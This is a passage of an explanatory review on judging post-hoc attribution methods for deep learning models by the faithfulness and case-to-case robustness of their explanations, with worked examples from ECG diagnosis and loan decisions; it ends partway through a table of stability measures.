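# Choosing an attribution method by the robustness of its explanations in high-stakes deep learning

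## Attribution methods and the several meanings of robustness

An attribution method scores how much each part of a model's input contributed to the model's output. The parts can be the pixels of an X-ray, the time steps of a heart recording or the fields of a loan application. Post-hoc methods do this for a trained deep learning model without changing it. Different methods often give different scores for the same decision, so anyone who wants to show explanations to a doctor or a loan officer has to choose among them. Researchers usually choose the method that is most accurate on average. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) proposes also considering robustness, a word with at least five meanings in this literature.

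In a hypothetical case, a classifier reads the electrocardiogram (ECG) of a patient with chest pain and outputs myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Each heartbeat on the trace has a tall spike, the R-peak, then a low stretch, the ST segment, then a rounded bump, the T-wave. Cardiologists diagnose ischaemia mainly from an ST segment that sits too high or too low. When an analyst runs one attribution method, Integrated Gradients, nearly all the highlighting lands on the R-peak and the T-wave. With plain gradients, the highlighting scatters along the whole beat. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) describes both patterns for an ischaemia classifier.

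The clinician wants to know what the model used for this patient, which may not be the ST segment that a textbook recommends. Trying attribution methods until one highlights the ST segment is therefore a poor way to choose which map to show.

### What the methods compute

The simplest method is the plain gradient, also called Saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It measures a pixel's importance by the size of the change in the predicted class's score when that pixel changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives the importance of every pixel.

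One known problem with gradients is that they can change sharply between inputs that look identical to a person. To smooth out these changes, SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to many copies of the input, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps.

Gradients can also miss an input's contribution where the output is flat. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises until x reaches 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives this example and a remedy, Integrated Gradients. The method needs a baseline input that represents "nothing there", such as a black image. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies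 each input's average gradient by that input's change from the baseline. With a baseline of 0, the average gradient here is 1/2 and x changes by 2, so x gets a score of 1, the entire change in the output. With many inputs, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also uses a reference input. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference, then sends the differences back through the network in a single pass. The contributions again add up to the total change in output. The user has to choose the reference, and a different reference can give a different explanation.

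A whole family of methods rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their real values one at a time, note how far the output moves at each switch, and average over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among methods whose scores sum to the output, only this rule gives nothing to absent features and never lowers a feature's score when its contribution to the model grows. The difficulty is the number of orders: ten features already have 3,628,800. The practical methods are therefore shortcuts:

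- Shapley value sampling averages over a random selection of orders.
- KernelSHAP switches features on and off in many combinations and recovers approximate Shapley values by a weighted linear regression on the results.
- DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT against a range of baselines and averages the scores.
- GradientSHAP adds noise to the input, picks random points on the way from a baseline, and averages the gradients there, multiplied by the distance from the baseline.

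KernelSHAP adapts LIME, the method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME generates random variants of one input by removing words or greying out image patches, runs the model on each variant, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. This layer holds many coarse grids, each of which records where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. For a common network, the result is a map of 14 by 14 cells, which the analyst stretches over the image.

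### Faithfulness without an answer key

Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model used. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how well the scores match what a human expert would have used. Ribeiro and colleagues recall a case in which patient ID numbers happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the data. If a model relied on the ID number, an explanation that ranked it first would look absurd to a doctor, but it would be faithful, and useful because it would expose the model's mistake.

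The main obstacle to checking explanations against the correct ones is that nobody has the correct ones. If the developers knew which parts of the trace their network relied on, they would not need an attribution method. And when an explanation looks wrong, either the method or the model could be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of any empirical test that cleanly separated the two cases.

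Even full knowledge of the model does not always determine which attribution is right. Suppose a lender's model sets the loan at the smaller of two limits, one based on income and one on collateral. If the income limit is 1 and the collateral limit is 3, the loan is 1. Measured from a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to income, because the income limit determined the loan. The Shapley value gives half to each, because the loan would have been zero if either limit were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues work through the same arithmetic and, although they proposed Integrated Gradients, call a preference between the answers "somewhat subjective".

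Without an answer key to check an explanation against, analysts usually run a corruption test. They rank the parts of the input by their attribution scores, corrupt the top-ranked ones (say, the top 15% of time steps) and run the model again. They then measure the score drop, which is the fraction of the predicted class's output that is lost. If the probability of ischaemia falls from 0.90 to 0.27, the score drop is 0.70. A large drop means that the highlighted parts mattered to the prediction. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) test ECG explanations this way in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, measuring the fall in a predicted risk score.

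One weakness of the test is that a corrupted trace may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may collapse for that reason alone. Wei and colleagues describe two remedies. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) retrains the model on corrupted inputs, but the test then evaluates explanations of a different model from the one in use. The other remedy mixes corrupted examples into the training data from the start, which doesn't help a hospital that bought a finished model. Redundancy is another weakness. If either of two signs in the trace is enough for the model's prediction, corrupting only one changes nothing, and a correct explanation can score poorly until both are corrupted.

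### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose a developer runs the corruption test on four patients. Method A has score drops of 0.95, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.04, an average of 0.71. Method B has 0.70, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64, an average of 0.67. Method A ranks higher by average faithfulness, which is how papers usually rank methods. But the fourth patient's clinician receives a map of regions that hardly affected the model's score, and nothing on the map indicates this.

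A score drop depends on the case as well as on the method. When a model is very sure of its decision, its output may hardly change whatever the analyst corrupts. In the example, Method B got a drop of 0.64 on the same patient and the same model, so the output could change, and Method A missed the features that change it.

An occasional bad explanation may not matter much to a developer who reads hundreds of them to find bugs in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model, which is roughly the developer's problem, from trusting a single prediction enough to act on it. A clinician has the second problem, because good explanations for other patients don't make up for a bad one for the patient being treated. Lending is similar. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers a rejected loan applicant who gets a list of things to change. Every item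 on that list has to be one that would alter the decision, or the applicant could spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

As Gumpfer and colleagues describe deployment, someone chooses an attribution method once and then uses it to explain every new case, although in principle someone could run a corruption test on each patient on arrival. A method chosen once has to be judged by how it behaves across many cases, including its bad ones.

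### Five things called robustness

Subhash and colleagues note that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity. The term "sensitivity" is even more confusing because it can name either a desirable property or an undesirable one. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the requirement that a feature that alone changes the prediction must get a non-zero score. In *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation for the widely used attribution library Captum, sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input changes very slightly, and lower is better.

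It helps to ask of each measure what changes and what stays fixed.

| Term | What changes | What stays fixed | The decision-maker's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-to-case consistency | The case | Model and method | Is the explanation for this patient likely to be as faithful as the average? |
| Input stability | The input, very slightly | Model and method | Would a trivially different recording have come with a different explanation? |
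| Run-to-run stability | The random draws inside the method | Model, method and case | Would a second run on the same patient give the same explanation? |
| Retraining stability | The random start of training | Model design, training data, method and case | Will the stated reasons change when the developer trains the model again? |
| Agreement between methods | The method | Model and case | Does the explanation depend on which method the analyst happened to pick? |

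Of the five measures, only case-to-case consistency involves faithfulness. It measures how evenly the score drops are spread across patients, though the explanations can and should differ between patients. The other four measures compare explanations with each other without testing whether any of them is right.

Wei and colleagues use "robustness" to mean consistency from case to case. Subhash and colleagues call a closely related property homogeneity and are mainly interested in differences between groups. If explanations are reliably better for one group of patients than for another, that is a fairness problem. A method with a score drop of 0.05 on every patient is perfectly consistent but useless, so Wei and colleagues examine consistency only after confirming that the average is acceptable.

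Input stability is probably the most common meaning of robustness. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, regard it as crucial that the explanation stays the same when a small change to the input doesn't affect the decision. They also want the explanation to change when a malicious alteration flips the decision. Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, illustrate the danger of unstable explanations with a chest X-ray. An alteration too small to see leaves the diagnosis unchanged but moves the highlighting elsewhere, and a physician who relies on the new map could put the patient's life at risk.

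An unstable explanation can still be accurate about the quantity it measures. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss a unit whose output is zero until its input reaches 10 and then rises one for one. When the input moves from 9.99 to 10.01, the output rises only from 0 to 0.01, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1. Both gradients are correct. SmoothGrad, with a reasonable amount of noise, would give about 1/2 at both points. This is far more stable, but it isn't the true slope at either point. Smilkov and colleagues would answer that a local average means more than a slope that fluctuates so fast. They may well be right, but that depends on what an explanation is for, which a stability score cannot determine.

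Run-to-run stability is a concern only for methods that use random sampling. SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP, Shapley value sampling, KernelSHAP and LIME draw random samples, and so does DeepSHAP if the analyst draws its baselines at random. Using more samples reduces the differences between runs but takes more computing time. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM give the same scores every time for a fixed model, input and settings. The plain gradient therefore has perfect run-to-run stability despite its very poor input stability in the example just given.

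Neural networks start training from random weights, so two runs with the same design and data can produce different networks of similar accuracy. Hutchinson and colleagues note that attribution maps are unstable even across models of identical architecture. Jyoti and colleagues expect a good method to give fairly similar explanations across such networks, a property they list under repeatability. A bank would also want similar explanations if it gave an applicant a reason in January, retrained its network, and had to defend that reason in March. But if the retrained network relies on different fields of the application, the explanation should change, and a method that hid the change would mislead the bank. The method is clearly at fault only when both networks compute the same function and the explanations still differ. Sundararajan and colleagues show that this can happen with DeepLIFT,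 whose scores depend on a network's internal structure as well as the function it computes.

Robustness can also mean agreement between methods, as in the example of the patient with chest pain. Wei and colleagues hold that all methods should give the same result for the same model and case. The lender's two limits suggest that this is too strict, since two sound methods can split credit differently without either being wrong. Agreement is also not strong evidence that an explanation is correct. Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP all scale their scores by how far the input lies from a baseline. Gumpfer and colleagues explain that on an ECG this pulls the scores towards the tall parts of the trace, whatever the model is doing. If all three methods point at the R-peak, the shared scaling may be the reason.

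An attribution method can score well on several measures of robustness and still give wrong explanations. An extreme example is a procedure that marks the R-peak of every beat, regardless of the model. Its input stability would be close to perfect, because a little noise in the recording does not move the R-peak. Its run-to-run stability would be perfect because it involves no randomness, and its retraining stability would be perfect because it does not depend on the model. It would even agree fairly well with methods that favour tall signals. But if the classifier detects ischaemia from the ST segment, the procedure's explanations would be wrong for every patient.

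## How explanation quality varies from case to case

A corruption test would expose the procedure that always marks the R-peak. If the classifier relies on the ST segment, corrupting the R-peak would barely lower its score for one patient after another. Wei and colleagues use this kind of test to measure case-to-case consistency, extending an earlier benchmark of averages that two of them co-wrote.

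### The benchmark of averages

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, compared six attribution methods on three kinds of network. The methods were Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling. The networks were a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small pattern detectors along a recording; a BiLSTM, which reads it one time step at a time in both directions; and a Transformer, which compares every time step with every other. The data were a synthetic set of waves, the FordA dataset of recordings from a car component, and 6,877 ECGs, of which 1,857 showed right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction.

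To prepare the networks for corrupted inputs, Turbé and colleagues trained them on series in which noise replaced up to 80% of the time steps, in blocks of one to seven. They conclude that any fall in the output during the test must reflect lost information. This is slightly too strong, because the training noise was placed at random, while the test noise replaces the time steps that an attribution method selects. A heartbeat with only its peaks missing may still be unlike anything the network was trained on.

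The test runs in two directions. Corrupting the highest-scoring time steps first should make the output collapse quickly, and corrupting the lowest-scoring ones first should hardly matter. The main metric is the area under a curve that plots the average score drop against the share of time steps corrupted, starting from the highest scores. Larger is better, and the maximum is 1. A second metric combines this area, T, with the corresponding area B for the lowest-first direction:

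T × (1 − B) / (T + 1 − B)

This is half the harmonic mean of T and 1 − B, so a perfect method would score only 0.5. The main metric gave the following results on the ECGs.

| Order in which time steps are corrupted | CNN | BiLSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.619 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.465 | 0.156 | 0.539 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.584 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.313 | 0.326 | 0.581 |
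| DeepLIFT | 0.280 | 0.165 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.025 | 0.099 | 0.150 |
| Random order | 0.047 | 0.088 | 0.156 |

DeepSHAP ranked first on the CNN and fifth on the BiLSTM, so a developer who changes the network may also have to change the attribution method. Across all three datasets, Shapley value sampling ranked first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and network, but it also took the most computing time.

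KernelSHAP hardly beat random ordering. It was ahead in five of the nine combinations, never by more than 0.033. This is likely because KernelSHAP has to estimate a separate coefficient for each input, and an ECG with 12 leads and 450 time steps has 5,400 inputs.

Turbé and colleagues also tested whether the scores are proportional to the time steps' effect on the output. All six methods are supposed to divide the output among the inputs, so time steps with a tenth of the positive credit should account for a tenth of the loss when noise replaces them. None of the methods produced scores that were proportional in this way. A clinician can therefore use a heat map to rank time steps, but not to estimate what percentage of the output each one contributed.

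### From an average to a distribution

All of these numbers are averages over a test set, which can hide large differences between cases. Wei and colleagues showed this by applying DeepSHAP to a synthetic task in which each case consists of slow waves with two short bursts of faster oscillation. The network has to decide whether the two burst frequencies add up to at least 60. Corrupting the top 15% of the time steps that DeepSHAP had marked as positive produced a seemingly good mean score drop of 0.66. The researchers then looked at four individual cases. In two of them, the marked time steps clustered in a burst and the score drop was large. In the other two, the marked time steps were scattered along the whole series, and corrupting them had almost no effect.

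Their proposal is to look at all the cases this way, in five steps:

1. Run the attribution method on a test case and keep the time steps with positive scores, meaning those that count in favour of the predicted class.
2. Replace the top k% of these time steps with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Run the model on the corrupted series X′ and compute the score drop, (S(X) − S(X′)) / S(X), where S is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original series X.
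4. Do the same for every test case and plot the distribution of the score drops.
5. Repeat at k = 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95.

The ten distributions are stacked in a ridge-line plot. With a good method, most cases move towards a drop of 1 while k is still small, whereas with a poor one, most stay near 0. Some distributions have two humps because the method works on some cases and fails on the others.

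A plot doesn't rank methods, so Wei and colleagues summarise each distribution by two statistics. Write mᵢ for the average, over all cases, of (score drop − mean score drop) raised to the power i. Then m₂ is the variance, and

skewness = m₃ / m₂^(3/2)

excess kurtosis = m₄ / m₂² − 3

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and it is negative when most cases score high and a tail of cases scores lower. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from a few extreme cases. Excess kurtosis subtracts 3 from this, so that a normal distribution has a value of zero. Wei and colleagues consider a method more robust when its skewness is more negative and its kurtosis is higher. The most robust of their example distributions has a skewness of −6.00 and an excess kurtosis of 36.75. To cover all levels of corruption, they rescale both statistics to between 0 and 1 and take the area under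 each curve as k rises. They then flip the area for skewness so that higher is better for both.

Their rule is still to screen on averages first, and they leave the analyst to decide what counts as a poor average.

In step 2, k% refers to the time steps that a method scored as positive, and methods differ in how many those are. If one method marks 400 time steps as positive and another marks 200, then at k = 15 the first loses 60 time steps and the second loses 30. Plotting the average-based metrics against the share of all time steps corrects for this difference. The two consistency metrics have no such correction, so a method can look better on them simply because it marks more of the recording.

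### How often consistency would change the choice

Wei and colleagues ran the same six methods and three kinds of network on one synthetic and 20 public datasets. The public datasets include the ECGs, Italian electricity demand, the brightness of stars and the movements of a robot dog, and each has between 361 and 16,637 recordings. All the datasets are time series, so the results give little evidence about X-rays or loan applications, though the procedure would work on any input that can be corrupted piece by piece.

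On the public datasets, DeepSHAP had the best average and the most consistent results for CNNs, while Shapley value sampling had both for BiLSTMs and Transformers. KernelSHAP had the worst average on every dataset with every network. On BiLSTMs and Transformers, DeepSHAP and the remaining methods did well on some datasets and badly on others.

So for each kind of network, an analyst who chose by average faithfulness and one who chose by consistency would have picked the same method. They might still have picked different methods on individual datasets, which the box plots can't show because they are grouped by network. The detailed figures for the synthetic data suggest that this would be uncommon. The BiLSTM's figures are below, averaged over one clean and three noisy versions of the data. Wei and colleagues rescaled each column so that the worst of the six methods gets about 0 and the best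 about 1.

| Method (BiLSTM, synthetic data) | Average faithfulness | Consistency by skewness | Consistency by kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Average faithfulness and skewness rank the methods in the same order, and this holds for the Transformer as well. For the CNN, the only difference is that GradientSHAP goes from 0.01 ahead of DeepLIFT to 0.01 behind it. The two average-based metrics differ more than that. On the CNN, Shapley value sampling is best by the first metric (0.99 to 0.95) and DeepSHAP is best by the second (1.00 to 0.74).

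Part of the link that Wei and colleagues report between average and robustness is arithmetic. A score drop can't exceed 1, so a method with a high average has most of its cases near that limit, and any variation has to extend downwards, which produces negative skewness. If every drop were either 0 or 1, the mean would completely determine the skewness, and the rankings by average and by robustness could never differ.

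Consistency could still help choose between methods whose average scores are close. In the benchmark by Turbé and colleagues, GradientSHAP and Shapley value sampling tied at 0.943 for the Transformer on synthetic data. On a Transformer with clean synthetic data, Wei and colleagues found that Shapley value sampling and DeepLIFT were close behind DeepSHAP in average faithfulness but well behind it in consistency. Consistency helps separate the methods in this case, provided it measures the right thing. However, DeepSHAP, which did best of the three on both measures, also failed on two of the four cases in the opening example.

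Researchers still often compare methods by averages. For example, *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) uses the software that Turbé and colleagues released and one other score.

### A consistent method that scores worst

To illustrate what skewness and kurtosis measure, suppose three methods each explain the same ten cases at a single level of corruption.

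| Method | Score drops | Mean | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine at 0.90, one at 0.10 | 0.82 | −2.67 | 5.11 | 0.10 |
| B | nine at 0.30, one at 0.20 | 0.29 | −2.67 | 5.11 | 0.20 |
| C | five at 0.80, five at 0.84 | 0.82 | 0 | −2 | 0.80 |

Method C gives every patient a usable explanation, yet it scores worst on both metrics. Its excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible for any distribution. Method A gives one patient in ten a nearly worthless explanation, yet it ties for first place with Method B, whose explanations are weak for everyone. Screening on averages removes B but can't separate A from C, because their averages are identical. Using the consistency metrics to break the tie then selects A.

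This happens because both formulas divide by a power of the variance, which cancels out the spread of the score drops. That is strange, because Wei and colleagues describe robustness as having score drops that "do not vary widely across samples", and the variance measures how widely they vary.

A failed explanation can also make a method look more robust. Suppose Method C goes wrong for one patient, whose score drop falls from 0.80 to 0.10. The skewness moves from 0 to −2.63 and the excess kurtosis from −2 to 4.99, and both changes count as improvements in robustness. A method with exactly the same score drop for every patient would get no robustness score, because the variance would be zero and the formulas would divide by it.

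Skewness works reasonably well when every method produces a mixture of clear successes and clear failures. It then depends only on the share of failures, and fewer failures give a better score, as they should. With one failure in ten it is −2.67, as for Method A, and with one in 40 it is about −6.1, close to the best example distribution in the study. On the synthetic data, the better methods cluster near a drop of 1, which is probably why the rankings by skewness looked sensible. But even then, skewness ignores how bad the failures are. If Method A's one bad case had a drop of 0.85 instead of 0.10, its skewness would still be −2.67.

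Kurtosis also doesn't distinguish unusually high scores from unusually low ones. A method that fails on one case in 40 gets the same kurtosis as one that succeeds on only one case in 40. In the study's tests on synthetic data, for example, KernelSHAP had the worst average faithfulness of the six methods on all three networks, yet its rescaled kurtosis was the highest of any method on the CNN (0.97) and the BiLSTM (0.99). Wei and colleagues correctly attribute this to KernelSHAP's score drops forming a sharp peak around zero, which means its explanations were consistently bad. Screening on averages would rule out KernelSHAP and Method B, but not Method A.

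The worked example uses one level of corruption, while the published metrics sum over ten. Including the other levels would help Method C only if its distribution had a more favourable shape at those levels, for reasons unrelated to how many patients got a bad explanation.

### Counting the failures

Simpler summaries avoid most of these problems. One is a low percentile, such as the score drop that 95% of cases exceed. Another is the share of cases below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, Method A fails on 10% of cases, Method B on all of them and Method C on none. Even the standard deviation works better than skewness or kurtosis. It is 0.24 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.02 for C, so once B is ruled out because of its average, C is the better choice because it varies less than A.

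Both summaries are also easier to explain to a doctor. A doctor can act on the statement that one explanation in ten highlights features the model barely used, but not on the area under a rescaled kurtosis curve.

Any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because some models lose half their output after almost any corruption, while the output of others barely changes. Comparing each explanation with chance is more natural. For each case, the analyst corrupts the same number of randomly chosen time steps, repeats this a few times, and counts how often the explanation does no better than the random selection. Turbé and colleagues already ran a random baseline for their averages, so doing this case by case only requires recording the individual results. It would also have immediately revealed KernelSHAP's poor performance.

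### When the case is to blame

A small score drop can also come from the case itself, when the model is very sure of its decision. Wei and colleagues describe such cases as far from the model's decision boundary, the line between one predicted class and another.

To test whether this changes the rankings, they used the synthetic data, where the distance to the boundary is known. The burst frequencies add up to between 20 and 100, and the boundary is at 60. They trained a Transformer with an extra penalty that pushed its probabilities to reflect the distance to the boundary. For example, a sum of 40 lies a quarter of the way up the range, so the model should give a probability of 0.75 to "below 60". Ordinary training would push that probability towards 1.

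With this calibrated model, the distributions of score drops moved towards the shape that Wei and colleagues call robust, and the methods ranked much as before. They conclude that the ranking does not depend on how sensitive individual cases are.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one kind of network on one synthetic dataset with a known formula for the distance, and nobody has such a formula for ischaemia. The calibrated Transformer is also a different model from the original, which is the objection Wei and colleagues raise against ROAR. The experiment also shows that a good part of what the metrics measure is a property of the model. The attribution methods stayed the same, yet their apparent robustness improved because the researchers had trained the model differently.

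On some cases, no explanation could have produced a large score drop. These cases lower the results of all six methods, which are tested on the same model and the same cases, so they distort comparisons between methods less than they distort a failure rate. One remedy is to subtract each method's score drop from the largest drop that any method achieved on that case, so that a low drop counts against a method only where another did better.

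It also helps to compare cases on which the model was about equally confident. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) sorts a pedestrian detector's detections into bins by their strength before any corruption, then compares explanations between two image domains only within each bin. Any remaining difference is less likely to come from weaker detections in one domain. An ECG analyst could do the same with the model's original probabilities, but many networks assign a probability close to 1 to nearly everything, so binning would do little to separate the cases.

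The same study avoids dividing by the original response in its main metric because the result becomes unstable when that response is weak. This is less of a problem for the score drop in classification. In a two-class problem, the predicted class starts with a probability of at least 0.5, so the denominator can't get close to zero. But the division makes drops hard to compare across patients. A fall in probability from 0.55 to 0.45 flips the decision and gives a score drop of 0.18, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 gives a larger score drop of 0.44 without changing the decision.

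### What the noise looks like to the model

The corruption itself can also determine the result. No time-series input is truly blank, because the model has to assign even a stretch of zeros or random noise to some class. If the model classifies noise as a healthy heart, corrupting a healthy patient's trace will leave the prediction at "healthy" wherever the noise is placed, and every attribution method will seem to fail on healthy patients.

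Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found this pattern in real data. They used four public datasets, two convolutional networks (ResNet and InceptionTime), five attribution methods and six ways of corrupting the input, plus a range of constant values. Their score is the predicted probability that remains when they corrupt the least important time steps first, minus the probability that remains when they corrupt the most important first, averaged over the steps. A score of 0 means the order made no difference.

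On FordA with InceptionTime and Gaussian noise, Integrated Gradients had an average score of 0.109. Baer and colleagues subtracted a penalty equal to half the gap between the two classes, which left 0.001. Since they had sampled both classes equally, one class must have averaged about 0.22 and the other almost exactly zero. The seemingly decent average came almost entirely from half of the cases. They also plotted individual scores on FordB, a related dataset, where the better methods likewise had long tails of high scores in one class and a tight cluster around zero in the other.

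Combining the two classes would produce a distribution with two humps, which Wei and colleagues interpret as a sign that a method captures what matters in some cases and misses it in others. Three of the four datasets (FordA, Wafer and ElectricDevices) are also among the 20 that Wei and colleagues used, and they too corrupt the data with Gaussian noise. Their networks were different, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in their results, but it is unlikely to vanish.

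The choice of corruption can even move a method from first place to last. On Wafer, a dataset from chip manufacturing, Baer and colleagues also tested feature occlusion, which masks each part of the input in turn and records how the output changes. With ResNet, it ranked first of the five methods, at 0.329, when they replaced time steps with local averages. When they used Gaussian noise instead, it ranked last, at −0.164, which is worse than a random order. The model, cases and explanations were the same in both tests.

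They advise reporting results separately for each class and testing each case with several corruptions that push the model towards different predictions. If an explanation passes with zeros but fails with noise, the analyst at least knows not to trust either result alone. Using several corruptions would multiply the computing time by their number, which seems acceptable for a test that a hospital runs once before deployment.

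A gap between classes in corruption-test scores may not mean that attribution methods explain one class better. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, using eight synthetic datasets in which they had planted the distinguishing feature and so knew where it was. The explanations located the feature better in the class with the stronger or longer signal in seven of the eight datasets, but the corruption test favoured the opposite class in six of the eight. Across individual cases, the two measures were nearly unrelated, with average correlations between −0.18 and 0.29.

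With ResNet on sine waves of different heights, Integrated Gradients located the feature better in the tall waves (0.262) than in the low ones (0.170). But with zeros as the corruption, its score was much lower for the tall waves (−0.067) than for the low ones (0.778).

This doesn't settle which measure was wrong, because a network may need only part of a planted feature or may use something outside it. An explanation that misses half the feature can therefore be fully faithful. Turbé and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier synthetic benchmark, and Baer and colleagues concede that it applies to their own. Still, these experiments contradict the assumption that a score drop proves an explanation found the right part of the signal. Other definitions of faithfulness exist, but they rank the same pair of explanations differently, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria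 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

### From a test set to one patient

Wei and colleagues hope that their approach will let a clinician see explanations "with associated uncertainty", but their metrics produce only one number for each method on each dataset. Every patient's explanation would therefore have the same uncertainty, however good or bad it was.

A failure rate has a clearer meaning but the same limitation. Suppose 60 of 1,500 test cases fall below the threshold. A new patient from the same population then has roughly a 4% chance of getting a bad explanation, which may be acceptable. But if all 60 cases belong to a diagnosis that only 150 of the patients have, the chance is 40% for those patients and zero for everyone else. The class effects suggest that such clustering is quite likely, so a developer should report the failure rate for each predicted diagnosis as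 well as for the whole test set.

The hospital could instead compute the score drop for the patient at hand and perhaps choose the method accordingly. However, a single score drop is an unreliable basis for that choice. Because the noise is random, corrupting the same trace again can give a different score drop, as can changing k slightly.

Research on circuits, small sets of connections inside a language model that reproduce some behaviour, has also found that a circuit can be faithful on average but very unfaithful on individual examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traces most of the bad scores to the way the faithfulness measure behaves rather than to missing important connections. The score for a single example could also swing up and down as the circuit grew. Something similar may be true of score drops, and a clinic that wanted to rely on them for single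 patients would have to check several levels of corruption, drawing the noise repeatedly at each.

Explanation quality is hardest to verify for rare conditions. If a test set contains 30 patients with a given diagnosis and the method fails on none of them, the true failure rate for that diagnosis could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the next patient resembles the 30 in the test set, which is doubtful when the recording comes from another hospital's machine.

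## Experiments that disturb the input or rerun the method

To measure input stability, an analyst changes the input slightly, runs the attribution method again and compares the two explanations. To measure run-to-run stability, the analyst reruns the method on the same input and compares the explanations.

Much of this work responds to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who showed in 2019 that invisible changes to an image can alter which parts an attribution method highlights without changing the model's prediction. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) report that plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were all vulnerable, and that other researchers later fooled LIME and DeepSHAP.

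### What each measure divides by

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Write E(x) for the list of scores that a method gives to input x, and ‖ ‖ for the size of a list of differences (square each one, add them up, take the root). Their local Lipschitz estimate is

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

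where the maximum is over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. In one test they searched for the worst x′ near a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, yet the two plain-gradient maps looked very different.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r:

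max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖, for all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

It is at most r times the Lipschitz estimate for the same neighbourhood. Its main advantage is that an analyst can estimate it reliably from random samples.

Both measures use raw scores. If a method multiplied all its scores by ten, its maps would look the same but it would appear ten times less stable. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore use the percentage change in each feature's score. They divide it by the change in one of three things: the input, the network's internal activations, or its logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. They call the results relative input, representation and output stability, although a higher value means a less stable explanation:

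max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / D

Here D is the chosen divisor, with a small minimum to avoid division by zero, and x′ must have the same predicted class as x.

Suppose a model has a single feature. A small change raises its value from 100 to 101, its attribution score from 0.40 to 0.50 and the logit from 2.0 to 2.5, and changes the internal activations by 10%. If this is the worst change in the neighbourhood, the five measures have the following values.

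| Measure | Change in the explanation | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.10 | Change in the input: 1 | 0.10 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.10 | Nothing | 0.10 |
| Relative input stability | 25% | Percentage change in the input: 1% | 25 |
| Relative representation stability | 25% | Percentage change in the activations: 10% | 2.5 |
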